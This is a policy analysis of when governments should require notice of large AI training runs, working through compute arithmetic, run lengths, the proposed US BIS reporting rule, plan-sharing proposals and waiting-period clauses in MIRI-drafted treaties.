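# When large AI training runs should be reported, and how much warning each choice gives

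## How a large training run unfolds and when it can be reported

Several laws, bills and draft treaties would require AI developers to tell someone, usually a government, about training runs that use a very large amount of computation. They differ on whether the report is due before training begins, when it begins, at points during it, or after it ends. The timing determines whether the recipient can still examine or stop the training, or can only learn that it happened.

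A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine what the model does with an input. It lasts from the start of pre-training, the long first stage on broad data, to the finished model. Regulators measure its size in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a duty applies; 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are common choices. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, defends using it because it loosely tracks capability and cost, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it.

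### From the decision to the release

The reference run is an invented example that makes the dates concrete. It uses 100,000 Nvidia H100-class chips, and its developer decides on it 180 days before the start, which is day 0. Pre-training lasts 90 days, post-training (the later stages that shape and extend the model's abilities) takes another 60, and the release comes on day 180. The table compares these dates with a typical sequence, which Erben and colleagues had to reconstruct because companies keep most of the process private and the dates vary a good deal.

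| Stage | Typical timing | Reference run | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, budget, planning of chips | 3 to 12 months before the start | day −180 | rough parameter count, most chips it could use |
| Design of the model | 1 to 3 months before | days −90 to −30 | architecture, amount of data, draft training plan |
| Small trial runs | 2 to 6 weeks before | days −42 to −14 | tested settings, a better estimate of computation |
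| Firm reservation of chips | up to 2 weeks before | days −14 to 0 | final configuration |
| Pre-training | 2 to 6 months for a full run | days 0 to 90 | measured use of computation |
| Post-training | varies | days 90 to 150 | exact total at the end |
| Testing and internal use | varies | days 150 to 180 | what the finished model can do |
| Release | varies | day 180 | how outsiders use it |

When the chips are not yet in place, the decision comes much earlier. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026.

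Trial runs can be large, both in total and individually. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research computing with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. The final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Their share of the actual operations is probably higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on how OpenAI made the model of that name, quotes OpenAI staff on "a number of very large de-risking runs". A duty that covers only the final run leaves out such trials, even if one of them crosses the threshold.

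In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection. During the run, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that they can test or use to resume training. They need these copies because hardware fails about every 30 minutes on 100,000 chips, according to Erben and colleagues. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, and increasingly into a problem-solver, largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

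In practice, companies overlap these stages. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, asked models about dated events to find where their knowledge stops. From the answers, Shankar inferred that all of Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards, as of August 2026, came from one pre-training run that ended around December 2025. Shankar also suggests that developers sometimes release a model built on an unfinished checkpoint if it already beats the previous model. Both claims are guesses from outside the companies. If both are right, several releases can share one pre-training run, and a model can be released before its pre-training run ends.

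### The arithmetic

The size of a run is the product of four numbers:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training achieves. An H100-class chip peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or 3.4 × 10^24 a day. The reference run crosses 10^25 FLOP on about day 3 and 10^26 on about day 29, and finishes pre-training on day 90 with about 3 × 10^26. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, pre-training costs between $320 million and $650 million.

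*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a forum discussion, applies the same figures hypothetically to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the model used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the hypothetical amount, and marks the estimate as imprecise. Outsiders can evidently be wrong by a factor of five about an unreported run. Frontier training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the reference run is large but unlikely to be the largest of 2026.

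Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pre-training, on chips that match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and links. At 25%, the reference run's pre-training would take 144 days.

A developer can also work from the design of the model:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters active at each step and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in training. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to calculate the correction. A model with 1 trillion active parameters and 51 trillion tokens would match the reference run. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP this way, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The chip-based and design-based methods can differ by up to a factor of two, but both can be used before day 0,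 so a developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP should be able to foresee crossing 10^25.

The finishing date is harder to predict. Staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* recalled that, as they fixed problems during the run, their estimate of the time left kept changing, at first from two years to "something tangible".

### Duration is a choice

The run length in the formula can vary, so ten times as many chips would finish the same computation in nine days instead of 90. The right-hand column of the table uses the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Colossus 2 is the largest known data centre in Epoch AI's November 2026 figures.

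| | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips | 1.5 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses 10^25 FLOP | day 3 | after 7 hours | after 5 hours |
| Crosses 10^26 FLOP | day 29 | day 3 | day 2 |
| Pre-training ends | day 90 | day 9 | day 6 |
| Pre-training left after 10^26 | 61 days | 6 days | 4 days |

These figures generously assume that utilisation stays at 40% and that the owner gives the whole cluster to one run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an analyst who says that tying up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company needs them to serve users and run experiments. But a run of a given size does take less time as clusters become more powerful. The same article cites leaked data suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and it counts an H100 as about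 three A100s. On that basis, the reference cluster could repeat the GPT-4 run in about eight days.

A notice period that suits one cluster can therefore fail on another. Suppose that a report falls due 30 days after the start. On 100,000 chips it arrives with 60 days of pre-training to go; on a million it arrives three weeks after pre-training has ended. A threshold in FLOP scales with the cluster, so the notice always comes a third of the way through this run at 10^26, but the remaining two-thirds shrink from 61 days to six. Lead time, the time between a notice and the start of training, behaves differently. Thirty days of it are thirty days on any cluster. (Lead time is negative if the notice comes after the start.)

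### How long frontier runs last

So far, developers have used their growing stock of chips to make runs larger, and have also let them get longer. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 language models that were among the five largest of their time, and found that training time had grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020 (90% interval: 1.3 to 1.5). In its older series, which covers notable models of all kinds since 2010, training time grew 1.2 times a year. Extrapolating the newer trend to the end of 2026 gives frontier runs of about seven months, slightly longer than the two to six months that Erben and colleagues call typical. The reference run, at 90 days, is towards the short end of that typical range.

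There is an economic reason to expect the lengthening to stop. A developer who wants a model by a fixed date can start now with today's chips and methods, or wait for better ones and have less time to use them. Say that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, and that a run has to live with whatever it started with. A run of length L then achieves an effective computation proportional to

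L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI takes progress in algorithms as threefold a year and progress in chip performance per dollar as 1.35-fold. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is the median that the institute reports (90% interval: 6.1 to 14.2 months). With its November 2026 figure for chips, 1.49-fold a year, the same sum gives 8.0 months. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten it further.

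On the current trend, frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a limit of one year instead, which runs would reach in about 2029. The model behind the shorter limit is simple, and one of its premises is shaky because Epoch AI accepts that developers can add new chips during a run. How developers respond to the limit matters more here than its exact date. Once they gain nothing by training longer, they will probably train on more chips or across several clusters at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

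How extra chips affect warning depends on how a developer uses them. A run with five times the computation on five times the chips still takes 90 days, but it crosses 10^26 FLOP on day 6 instead of day 29, so a threshold notice comes earlier in the run. If the developer instead uses the extra chips to finish a run of the old size sooner, the notice gives less warning.

Start dates also change. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). An early notice with a fixed start date could easily be off by that much.

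### The growing share of post-training

In January 2025 Amodei wrote that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players", as quoted a year later in the newsletter Signal to Noise. That spending has since grown, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months drew its gains from post-training alone. A rule that required notice only of new pre-training runs would not have covered any of those later models.

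The highest figures for the share come from newsletters. *Signal to Noise* gives 80% of frontier training computation. *Model Drop* reports that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, used 85% of the compute budget for its Composer 2.5 model of May 2026 on post-training. Cursor started from an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, so its figure is weak evidence about developers who pre-train their own models. Experiments give lower figures. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) worked out the best division of a fixed budget for small models, and the share for RL rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. Frontier models are around a thousand times larger, so the rise with model size is better evidence about them than the percentages themselves.

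Pre-training also continues to improve models. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) draws on OpenAI's measurements of how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model, predict unseen code. A reporting rule has to account for both stages.

Counting post-training in FLOP understates the time it takes. Much of RL consists of generating attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation for RL in the body of their article and 1 to 10% in the appendix. If the reference run's 100,000 chips worked at 10% utilisation through the 60 days of post-training, they would add about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Post-training would then account for a seventh of the run's total FLOP but two-fifths of its days.

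Post-training also makes the start of training harder to identify. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer who extends an existing model can skip the design stage and some trial runs, which leaves less time between the decision and the finished product. Under continuous training, in which a developer updates one model indefinitely, there may be no clear start or end to report.

### Four moments, three purposes

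On the reference calendar, a notice of intention can come at any time from day −180 to day 0. A notice at the start comes on day 0, or on day 3 or day 29 if it is due only when the run crosses a threshold. Milestone reports fall due during training, when the run reaches a set date, amount of computation or level of capability. A notice after the end comes on day 90 at the earliest if the rule counts only pre-training, and on day 150 if the notice is due only once the model is finished. Early notices give more warning but are less certain, because plans change.

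How useful the warning time is depends on what the recipient plans to do with it. A recipient who only needs to know that the run exists and who is behind it can be told at any of the four moments, although a report on day 150 is of little use to anyone who wanted to prepare. Before day 0, inspectors can examine only plans, chips and security arrangements. Checkpoints exist from the first days of training, and the model that people will use exists from day 150.

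Preserving the option to halt a run is the most demanding purpose of reporting. The recipient's response time, from receiving a notice to completing an inspection, a halt or another response, has to fit within the rest of the run. A regulator that acts between day 150 and day 180 can still block the release, but by then the parameters exist, and the developer can use them internally or a thief can copy them. Waiting therefore helps the regulator inspect the model but leaves less time to halt the run. On the million-chip cluster, pre-training lasts nine days, so the regulator has only that long to resolve the conflict.

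It also matters who receives the report. A home regulator can have legal power to demand documents, enter a building or order a stop. It may also have other sources of information. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. These evaluators could learn of a run without formal notice.

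A treaty body has only the powers its members grant it, and a state has none inside a rival's borders. Both must also work out whether the notice is true and whether there are runs that nobody declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat these as separate problems in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Their analysis covers the use of thousands of chips for multiple months, which includes the reference run but, read literally, not the nine-day version of it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could begin physical inspections of data centres immediately if given access, but that most technical methods of checking need years of research first.

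The public can only be aware. Notice to the public also reaches competitors, which gives developers a reason to want early notices kept confidential.

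## Notifying the intention to train

A notice of intention reaches the regulator before day 0, when the run is still only budgets, designs and bookings. Outsiders cannot see an intention, so whoever drafts the duty must choose a visible sign of one, and decide who reports, how far ahead the duty reaches and what happens when the plan changes. American officials made many of these choices in an executive order of October 2023 and a proposed rule of September 2024. The order has been revoked and the rule apparently never took effect, but the texts are detailed enough to work out how much warning they would have given.

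### The American order and the proposed rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. These are large, general models that could, for example, make it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. Companies had to report ongoing and planned training, how they protected it, who held the finished parameters, and the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities).

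Before training, a developer cannot be sure that a model will have such abilities, so the order used the amount of computation as a practical test. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. The past tense is odd in a duty to report plans. The order also set no deadline for reporting a particular run.

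Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began on January 26, 2024 with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It then proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. The rule would have required American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone located in the United States, to report to BIS if they conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. Inside Government Contracts, a law-firm blog, noted that intent alone would trigger the duty. A parallel duty covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. The reference cluster's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is about 1% below that threshold.

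Companies would have emailed BIS four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October. A notice due on April 15 had to cover everything planned up to October 15. The email only had to identify the activities, and BIS would then send questions. The company had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete a partial filing and 7 days to clarify an answer. A company with nothing left to report had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop filing. Failure to report could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). The fine is trivial for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run. The rule did not require companies to wait for BIS's response before they started training.

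The preamble and the rule are inconsistent in places. The preamble counts the six months from the end of the quarter, so an April 15 notice would cover plans only through September 30. The preamble also requires notice of activities in the quarter just ended, while the rule's paragraph on notices mentions only activities planned for the next six months. Read literally, that paragraph would let a developer with enough chips decide on a run after one reporting date, finish it before the next, and have no plan to report. BIS clearly meant to catch such runs, but the wording would have needed fixing in the final rule.

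A more serious gap is that the rule did not define a "plan". In the reference run, the developer settles the budget on day −180 but makes firm reservations of chips only in the last two weeks. If the budget decision counts as the plan, the six-month horizon covers the whole preparation. If only the firm reservation counts, notice can come at most 14 days ahead, and a quarterly reporting date has only about a 15% chance of falling within those 14 days. A company that wanted to avoid giving notice could prepare everything else and delay signing the reservations until just after a reporting date. Defining a plan by a dated document, such as the budget approval or the order for chips, would close most of this gap.

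Inside a large company, several teams hold parts of the plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, wrote that a report would need contributions from the people who run the computing infrastructure, the modelers, the testers, the lawyers, and the business staff who forecast customers' demand for computing. The rule placed the duty on the company and named no responsible officer. For foreign customers who rent American chips, the order instead directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring the cloud provider to report large training runs. Such a report follows a transaction, so it may come later than notice of a plan, but it is based on firmer evidence.

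### How much warning the rule would have given

A developer that decides on a run more than six months ahead has to include it in the first quarterly notice after the start date comes within six months. That notice comes at most three months after that point, so it arrives between three and six months before training starts. The average is four and a half months if start dates fall evenly across the year.

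The developer of the reference run decides to train on day −180. If the run starts on March 1, the first notice is due on October 15, day −137. If BIS responded instantly at every step and the company took all the time it was allowed, BIS would receive the last clarification on December 5, day −86. The developer begins to design the model only around day −90, so most of those answers would describe a budget, a rough size and a set of chips. The January 15 notice, on day −45, would contain much more, and the first answers to BIS's questions about it would be due around day −15. The run would pass 10^26 FLOP more than two weeks before the April notice on day 45.

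Late decisions get much less warning. If a developer decides *d* months before the start, and *d* is less than three, then

chance of a notice before the start = d / 3

If a developer decides on a run one month before it starts, there is about a 33% chance that the first notice comes before the start. Otherwise, the notice comes up to two months after the start, which on the reference cluster is still during pre-training. On a million chips, pre-training takes nine days, so there is about a 10% chance that the notice comes during pre-training and a 57% chance that it comes afterwards.

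These odds assume that the decision falls at random between reporting dates, but a developer can choose when to decide. If it decided on a run and began it on April 16, it would first have to report on July 15, day 90, when the reference run's pre-training ends. A developer is unlikely to decide overnight on a new base model costing at least $320 million. A quick decision to extend an existing model is more plausible, because that takes less preparation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that favors strong controls on AI, told BIS that rapid progress makes it hard for developers to know all their activities for the next six months, and that post-training improvements can raise performance in less time than a large run takes (MIRI, 2024).

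### The dispute over frequency

BIS argued that quarterly reports would give the government timely information on a schedule that companies could plan around, and asked for comments on the frequency and on alternatives. Industry groups wanted fewer reports. CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer and internet companies, proposed reports once or twice a year and 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. The Chamber of Commerce wanted annual reports only.

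They argued mainly that reporting would be too burdensome. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours of work a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Both groups called this far too low, the Chamber after surveying its members, but neither gave its own figure. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, expected the work to be little more than "an e-mail or two" every few months. That is a fair description of the notices, but it leaves out the answers to BIS's questions, which would take most of the time. Even at ten times BIS's estimate and $300 per hour of staff time, each company would spend about $1 million a year, or about 0.3% of the lowest estimate of the reference run's pre-training cost. Cost is therefore a weak objection, but the work would take up the time of technical experts whom companies can hardly spare.

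CCIA's case was stronger on clarity. It found the definition of a training run too vague and asked BIS to list activities that companies need not report. The draft counted "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including pre-training and fine-tuning, so a large trial run would count if it crossed 10^26 by itself. The draft didn't say whether a developer who extends an old model must add the computation already spent on it, which determines whether many post-training runs would count. CCIA also wanted companies to be able to confirm that nothing had changed instead of repeating a detailed report. The preamble said companies could do this, but the rule's text provided for a confirmation only from companies with no activities to report.

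Less frequent reports would have cost a good deal of warning. The table assumes that the six-month horizon stays as it is.

| Schedule | Run planned more than six months ahead | Run decided one month ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, as proposed | always reported before the start, 3 to 6 months ahead | 1 in 3 reported before the start; otherwise up to 2 months after it |
| Twice a year | always reported before the start, 0 to 6 months ahead | 1 in 6; otherwise up to 5 months after |
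| Once a year | half reported before the start, 0 to 6 months ahead | 1 in 12; otherwise up to 11 months after |
| Quarterly, plus notice within a week of an unplanned decision | always reported before the start, 3 to 6 months ahead | always reported before the start, about 3 weeks ahead |

If reports were annual, a developer could decide on the reference run, train it and release it between two reports. Having each report cover the next twelve months would help with runs planned long in advance, and the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on such annual forecasts. But AI developers know little about what they will be training a year from now.

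The last row follows MIRI's proposal. A company that unexpectedly decided on a run above the threshold would have to tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week, and report departures from its stated plans in the same way. MIRI argued that this might also remove the incentive to start a risky run just after a report. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, similarly recommended reports outside the quarterly schedule to catch sudden breakthroughs. This change adds more warning than any other that commenters suggested, and it requires no extra reports in a quarter without surprises.

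MIRI also wanted the interval between reports to match the typical length of a large run. A quarter is about as long as the reference run's pre-training, so the nine-day version would need a report about every nine days. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) calculates in a footnote that a cluster at the rule's own threshold of 10^20 operations per second could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 11 days. This assumes that the chips run at full peak speed; at 40% utilisation the run would take 29 days. When runs are this short, a notice tied to the decision to train works better than any fixed reporting schedule.

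### What became of the order and the rule

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, he told his advisers to identify actions under the old order that might conflict with his new AI policy. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, when the policy database AGORA recorded it in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). No final version or formal withdrawal seems to have followed.

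In theory, a later administration could try again. BIS had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information and inspect premises to make sure industry can support national defense. Critics said the order stretched the act too far, but nobody challenged it in court before it was revoked, so no court settled the question. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the risk of litigation is too high for the government to depend on the act. It adds that even if the government could legally require reports on large training runs, it could not necessarily restrict a model's release. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) had supported the rule but urged Congress to authorize it explicitly.

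The current federal arrangement does not depend on plans to train. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, does not impose licensing or mandatory clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains. On the reference calendar, this access would come around day 150, when the model is finished.

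### Belfield's case for sharing plans

Companies can also share their plans without a law requiring it. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "before and during training", as appropriate, and to be open about how they did it. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what this could involve before a run begins. The list includes the expected start and end dates, computation and level of capability, and whether that level comes near any risk threshold. It also includes the training data, the location and ownership of the cluster, the security measures, the plans for monitoring the run, and the testers' names and the time and resources they will have.

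Belfield expects three benefits. Governments would no longer learn of a powerful model from a company's blog post, and would be less likely to overreact. Testers, cyber-defenders, police and schools could prepare. Outsiders could compare what a company had promised with what it did, for instance by checking whether testers got as many weeks as it had announced.

Much of this depends more on the end date than on the start date. If a testing institute learned of the reference run on day −14, it would have 164 days before the model was finished, which is ample time to reserve staff. A regulator that wanted better security at the data centre before training began would have only two weeks. Belfield does not say how far ahead of a run companies should share their plans, so the proposal could give the institute enough time but not the regulator.

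The paper also suggests checking the figures against each other, since duration, computation, amount of data and expected capability should be in some proportion. If a developer declared 100,000 H100-class chips for 90 days but only 10^26 FLOP, the implied utilisation would be 13%, below Denain and Wu's range for pre-training, and a regulator would have good reason to ask what else the chips were doing. This check catches careless reports, but a developer who wants to deceive the regulator can make up figures that agree.

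Belfield responds to the concern about burden by arguing that companies "will already hold all of the information", because nobody starts such an expensive run without plans, risk assessments and internal checks. How true this is depends on the date, as the reference calendar shows.

| What Belfield would have companies share | Six months before the start | Two weeks before the start |
|---|---|---|
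| Start date | a target | nearly firm |
| End date | a rough guess | a range: day 90 at 40% utilisation, day 144 at 25% |
| Computation | an order of magnitude | within about a factor of two |
| Training data | partly chosen | mostly settled |
| Cluster and security | the expected site | known |
| Capability | a forecast | a forecast informed by trial runs |

The claim is largely correct for the physical facts of the run two weeks ahead, but six months ahead a company has little more than targets. On either date, the company can only forecast the model's capability, and Belfield accepts that perfect prediction is impossible and that surprises happen during training. Capability also depends on post-training, which the developer may still be planning when pre-training begins. BIS's January 2024 survey shows that companies could answer questions about their plans when the government required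 it. Their answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the companies went on to do.

Belfield concedes that dates, computation and capability can be commercially sensitive. A competitor could use them to estimate the release date, the model's performance and the developer's costs, and might change its own plans to release first. Details of the cluster and its security could help an attacker. Belfield proposes publishing a limited version of the notification and giving the full one to trusted recipients such as the home government.

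Belfield adds that keeping a cluster's location secret will soon protect little, because a one-gigawatt cluster would be too big to be economical for anything except frontier training. This argument no longer holds up well, because companies now also need their chips to serve users and run experiments. A rival or an attacker who can see a giant data centre therefore does not know what is running in it.

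A start date alone reveals less than companies may fear, because one pre-training run can lead to several releases at uncertain dates. Companies sometimes publish start dates themselves, as Anthropic did for its January run. A leak of the complete file is a more serious concern. CCIA objected to sending it by email and wanted an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. MIRI proposed tiers of secrecy, with algorithmic secrets at the top, and warned against using the data's sensitivity to justify reporting too little. The industry's demands are easier to meet than MIRI's, since better security and a clear exemption would not delay notices.

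### When the plan changes

A fair criticism of early notices is that their dates will often be wrong, because plans change. How often is unknown, because companies rarely publish both the planned and the actual start of a run. Early starts matter more than late ones, since a run that starts six weeks early cuts the shortest lead time under the quarterly rule from three months to about six weeks. A late start gives the regulator more time than it expected, though it may have wasted some preparation. Cancelled runs take up some of the regulator's attention, but BIS counted at most 15 companies above its thresholds, so false alarms would have been few.

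The proposed rule's 14-day deadline for corrections applied to incomplete filings. A filing that was complete when submitted but later became wrong could stand until the next quarterly reporting date. If the rule had been in force, a company that delayed a run as Anthropic did would have reported on October 15, 2026 that the run would start in November. After postponing it in November, the company would have had no duty to correct the date until January 15. For two months, BIS would have believed that the run was under way.

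Prompt reports of "deviations from the stated plans", as MIRI proposes, would fix this, but developers adjust their plans constantly, and requiring them to report every adjustment would make the important ones hard to spot. An earlier start date should require an immediate update because it shortens the warning. So should a large increase in chips, which can bring the end of the run forward even if the start stays the same. For example, moving the reference run from 100,000 chips to a million takes 81 days off its pre-training. A delay of a week or two could wait for the next regular notice. The Future of Life Institute wanted a similar one-week deadline for reporting unforeseen dangerous capabilities, but such a report is closer to a milestone report than to a plan update.

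Letting developers report ranges would reduce the number of updates. Instead of a March 1 start, the developer of the reference run could report a start between March 1 and April 15, and pre-training of 90 to 144 days. The regulator would prepare for the earliest date, and the developer would have to send an update only if it expected to fall outside the range. A developer could abuse this by giving a range too wide to be useful to the regulator, so a rule could limit the width and tighten the limit as the start approaches, say to two months when the start is half a year away and to one week in the final month.

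The estimate of computation should also be a range. If estimates are uncertain by a factor of two either way, the reference run's 3 × 10^26 FLOP could end up anywhere between 1.5 and 6 × 10^26, and the developer would have to report in any case because the whole range is above 10^26. But a run planned at 7 × 10^25 could end up at 1.4 × 10^26. Its developer could wait until the run was well advanced to give notice if the duty depended only on the central estimate, whereas a duty that applied whenever the top of the range crossed the threshold would require notice at the planning stage. The European Union requires notice once a developer expects to reach a threshold, which leaves more to the developer's judgment of what is likely.

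## Waiting periods and approval before training

The proposed American rule would have required quarterly reports to the government but would not have delayed training. A developer who decided on a run one month ahead would have had a one-in-three chance of reporting it before the start. A waiting period guarantees a minimum lead time because training may not begin until a fixed time after the notice. With a 30-day waiting period, the regulator always receives notice at least 30 days before training starts, whether pre-training takes 90 days or nine.

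Such a rule also has to specify what happens if the regulator hasn't answered by the end of the waiting period. The developer could be allowed to start training, or could have to wait for approval, however long that takes. The second option is effectively a licensing requirement and doesn't need a fixed waiting period.

### Two drafts from the same circle

People at or close to MIRI drafted both versions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In November 2025, four MIRI researchers published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

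Both drafts ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, apply their approval clauses to runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and do not regulate smaller runs. The reference run is 300 times the ban threshold, so both drafts would prohibit it, however long its developer waited. But a regulator could attach the same approval clauses to any threshold.

Under Article IV of the earlier draft, a state must report a run to a new international agency before it begins. The report includes all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and the agency's staff get supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved. The agency can extend this period any number of times by giving notice that it needs more time. A state can appeal against "excessive delays" to the agency's director or to a 15-member council that decides most matters by majority. The draft sets no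 maximum length for an extension and no deadline for deciding an appeal.

This is a weak form of consent by silence, because the agency can turn it into refusal with a one-line message. It does protect developers if the agency is paralysed or has lost the file. An overworked agency would probably extend every review routinely, and the 30-day limit would then have little effect. Capping extensions, or requiring the agency to give reasons for them, would have preserved more of the default approval.

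The November paper drops the waiting period and instead requires inspectors from the United States and China, both present at the training facility, to approve the run in writing before it starts. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either can refuse the run or demand changes. The paper sets no deadline for their decision. A state that objects to a refusal can open a dispute, and the other side then has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The dispute then goes to an executive council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, so the state whose inspector refused the run could also block the appeal.

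One clause partly restores consent by letting the agreement's technical body grant "a presumption of approval" to kinds of training its director considers safe, such as training for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. It is unclear whether both inspectors would still have to sign for those runs.

Scher and colleagues give no reason for dropping the 30 days. Their commentary on Article IV explains the thresholds and the rules on access to data, but doesn't mention the earlier default. The most likely explanation is in their notes on other articles, where they expect that both powers "will require independent verification founded on their own analysis". If each power must rely on its own analysis, a shared agency's silence can't count as consent from either.

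Other clauses changed in the same direction. The earlier draft let owners move AI chips after 14 days' notice, provided the agency had a chance to observe, while the paper requires approval for every move. The earlier draft also kept information about declared runs confidential unless the runs broke the treaty, while the paper has the technical body share it with the US and Chinese governments. These changes fit the explanation, which is still an inference.

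MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the two inspectors and sketches a path to the agreement. The United States and China would first track their own AI hardware and share limited information, then notify each other of major runs in advance. Approval would come only later, once they had tested ways of checking each other's claims.

The argument for acting before training, not just before release, is that a dangerous model needs controlling for as long as it exists. Once it exists, governments would have to police how people use it as well as how developers train the next one. But, as Scher and colleagues accept, nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. In practice, inspectors would be approving the run's size, methods and data, and hoping that these are a good enough guide to what the model will be able to do.

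They would also have many runs to approve. According to the paper, 16 H100 chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. At the chip prices used for the reference run, that costs between $4,000 and $8,000, which a university lab could afford. On 1,000 chips at 40% utilisation, the same run takes seven hours and the largest permitted run takes 29 days, so a 30-day wait would be longer than any run such a cluster could legally do.

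### Waiting periods in other fields

American law has used waiting periods for decades, mostly with silence as consent.

| | Length of the wait | If the agency stays silent | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large mergers | 30 days, longer after a further request | the companies may merge | further request in about 2% of cases |
| First human trials of a drug | 30 days | the trial may begin | hold in about 9% of cases |
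| New chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | production may begin | some action in about 11% of cases |
| New chemicals since 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | production may not begin | under 10% of reviews finished in 90 days |
| Earlier treaty draft | 30 days, extendable without limit | the run may begin | untested |
| November 2025 paper | none set | the run may not begin | untested |

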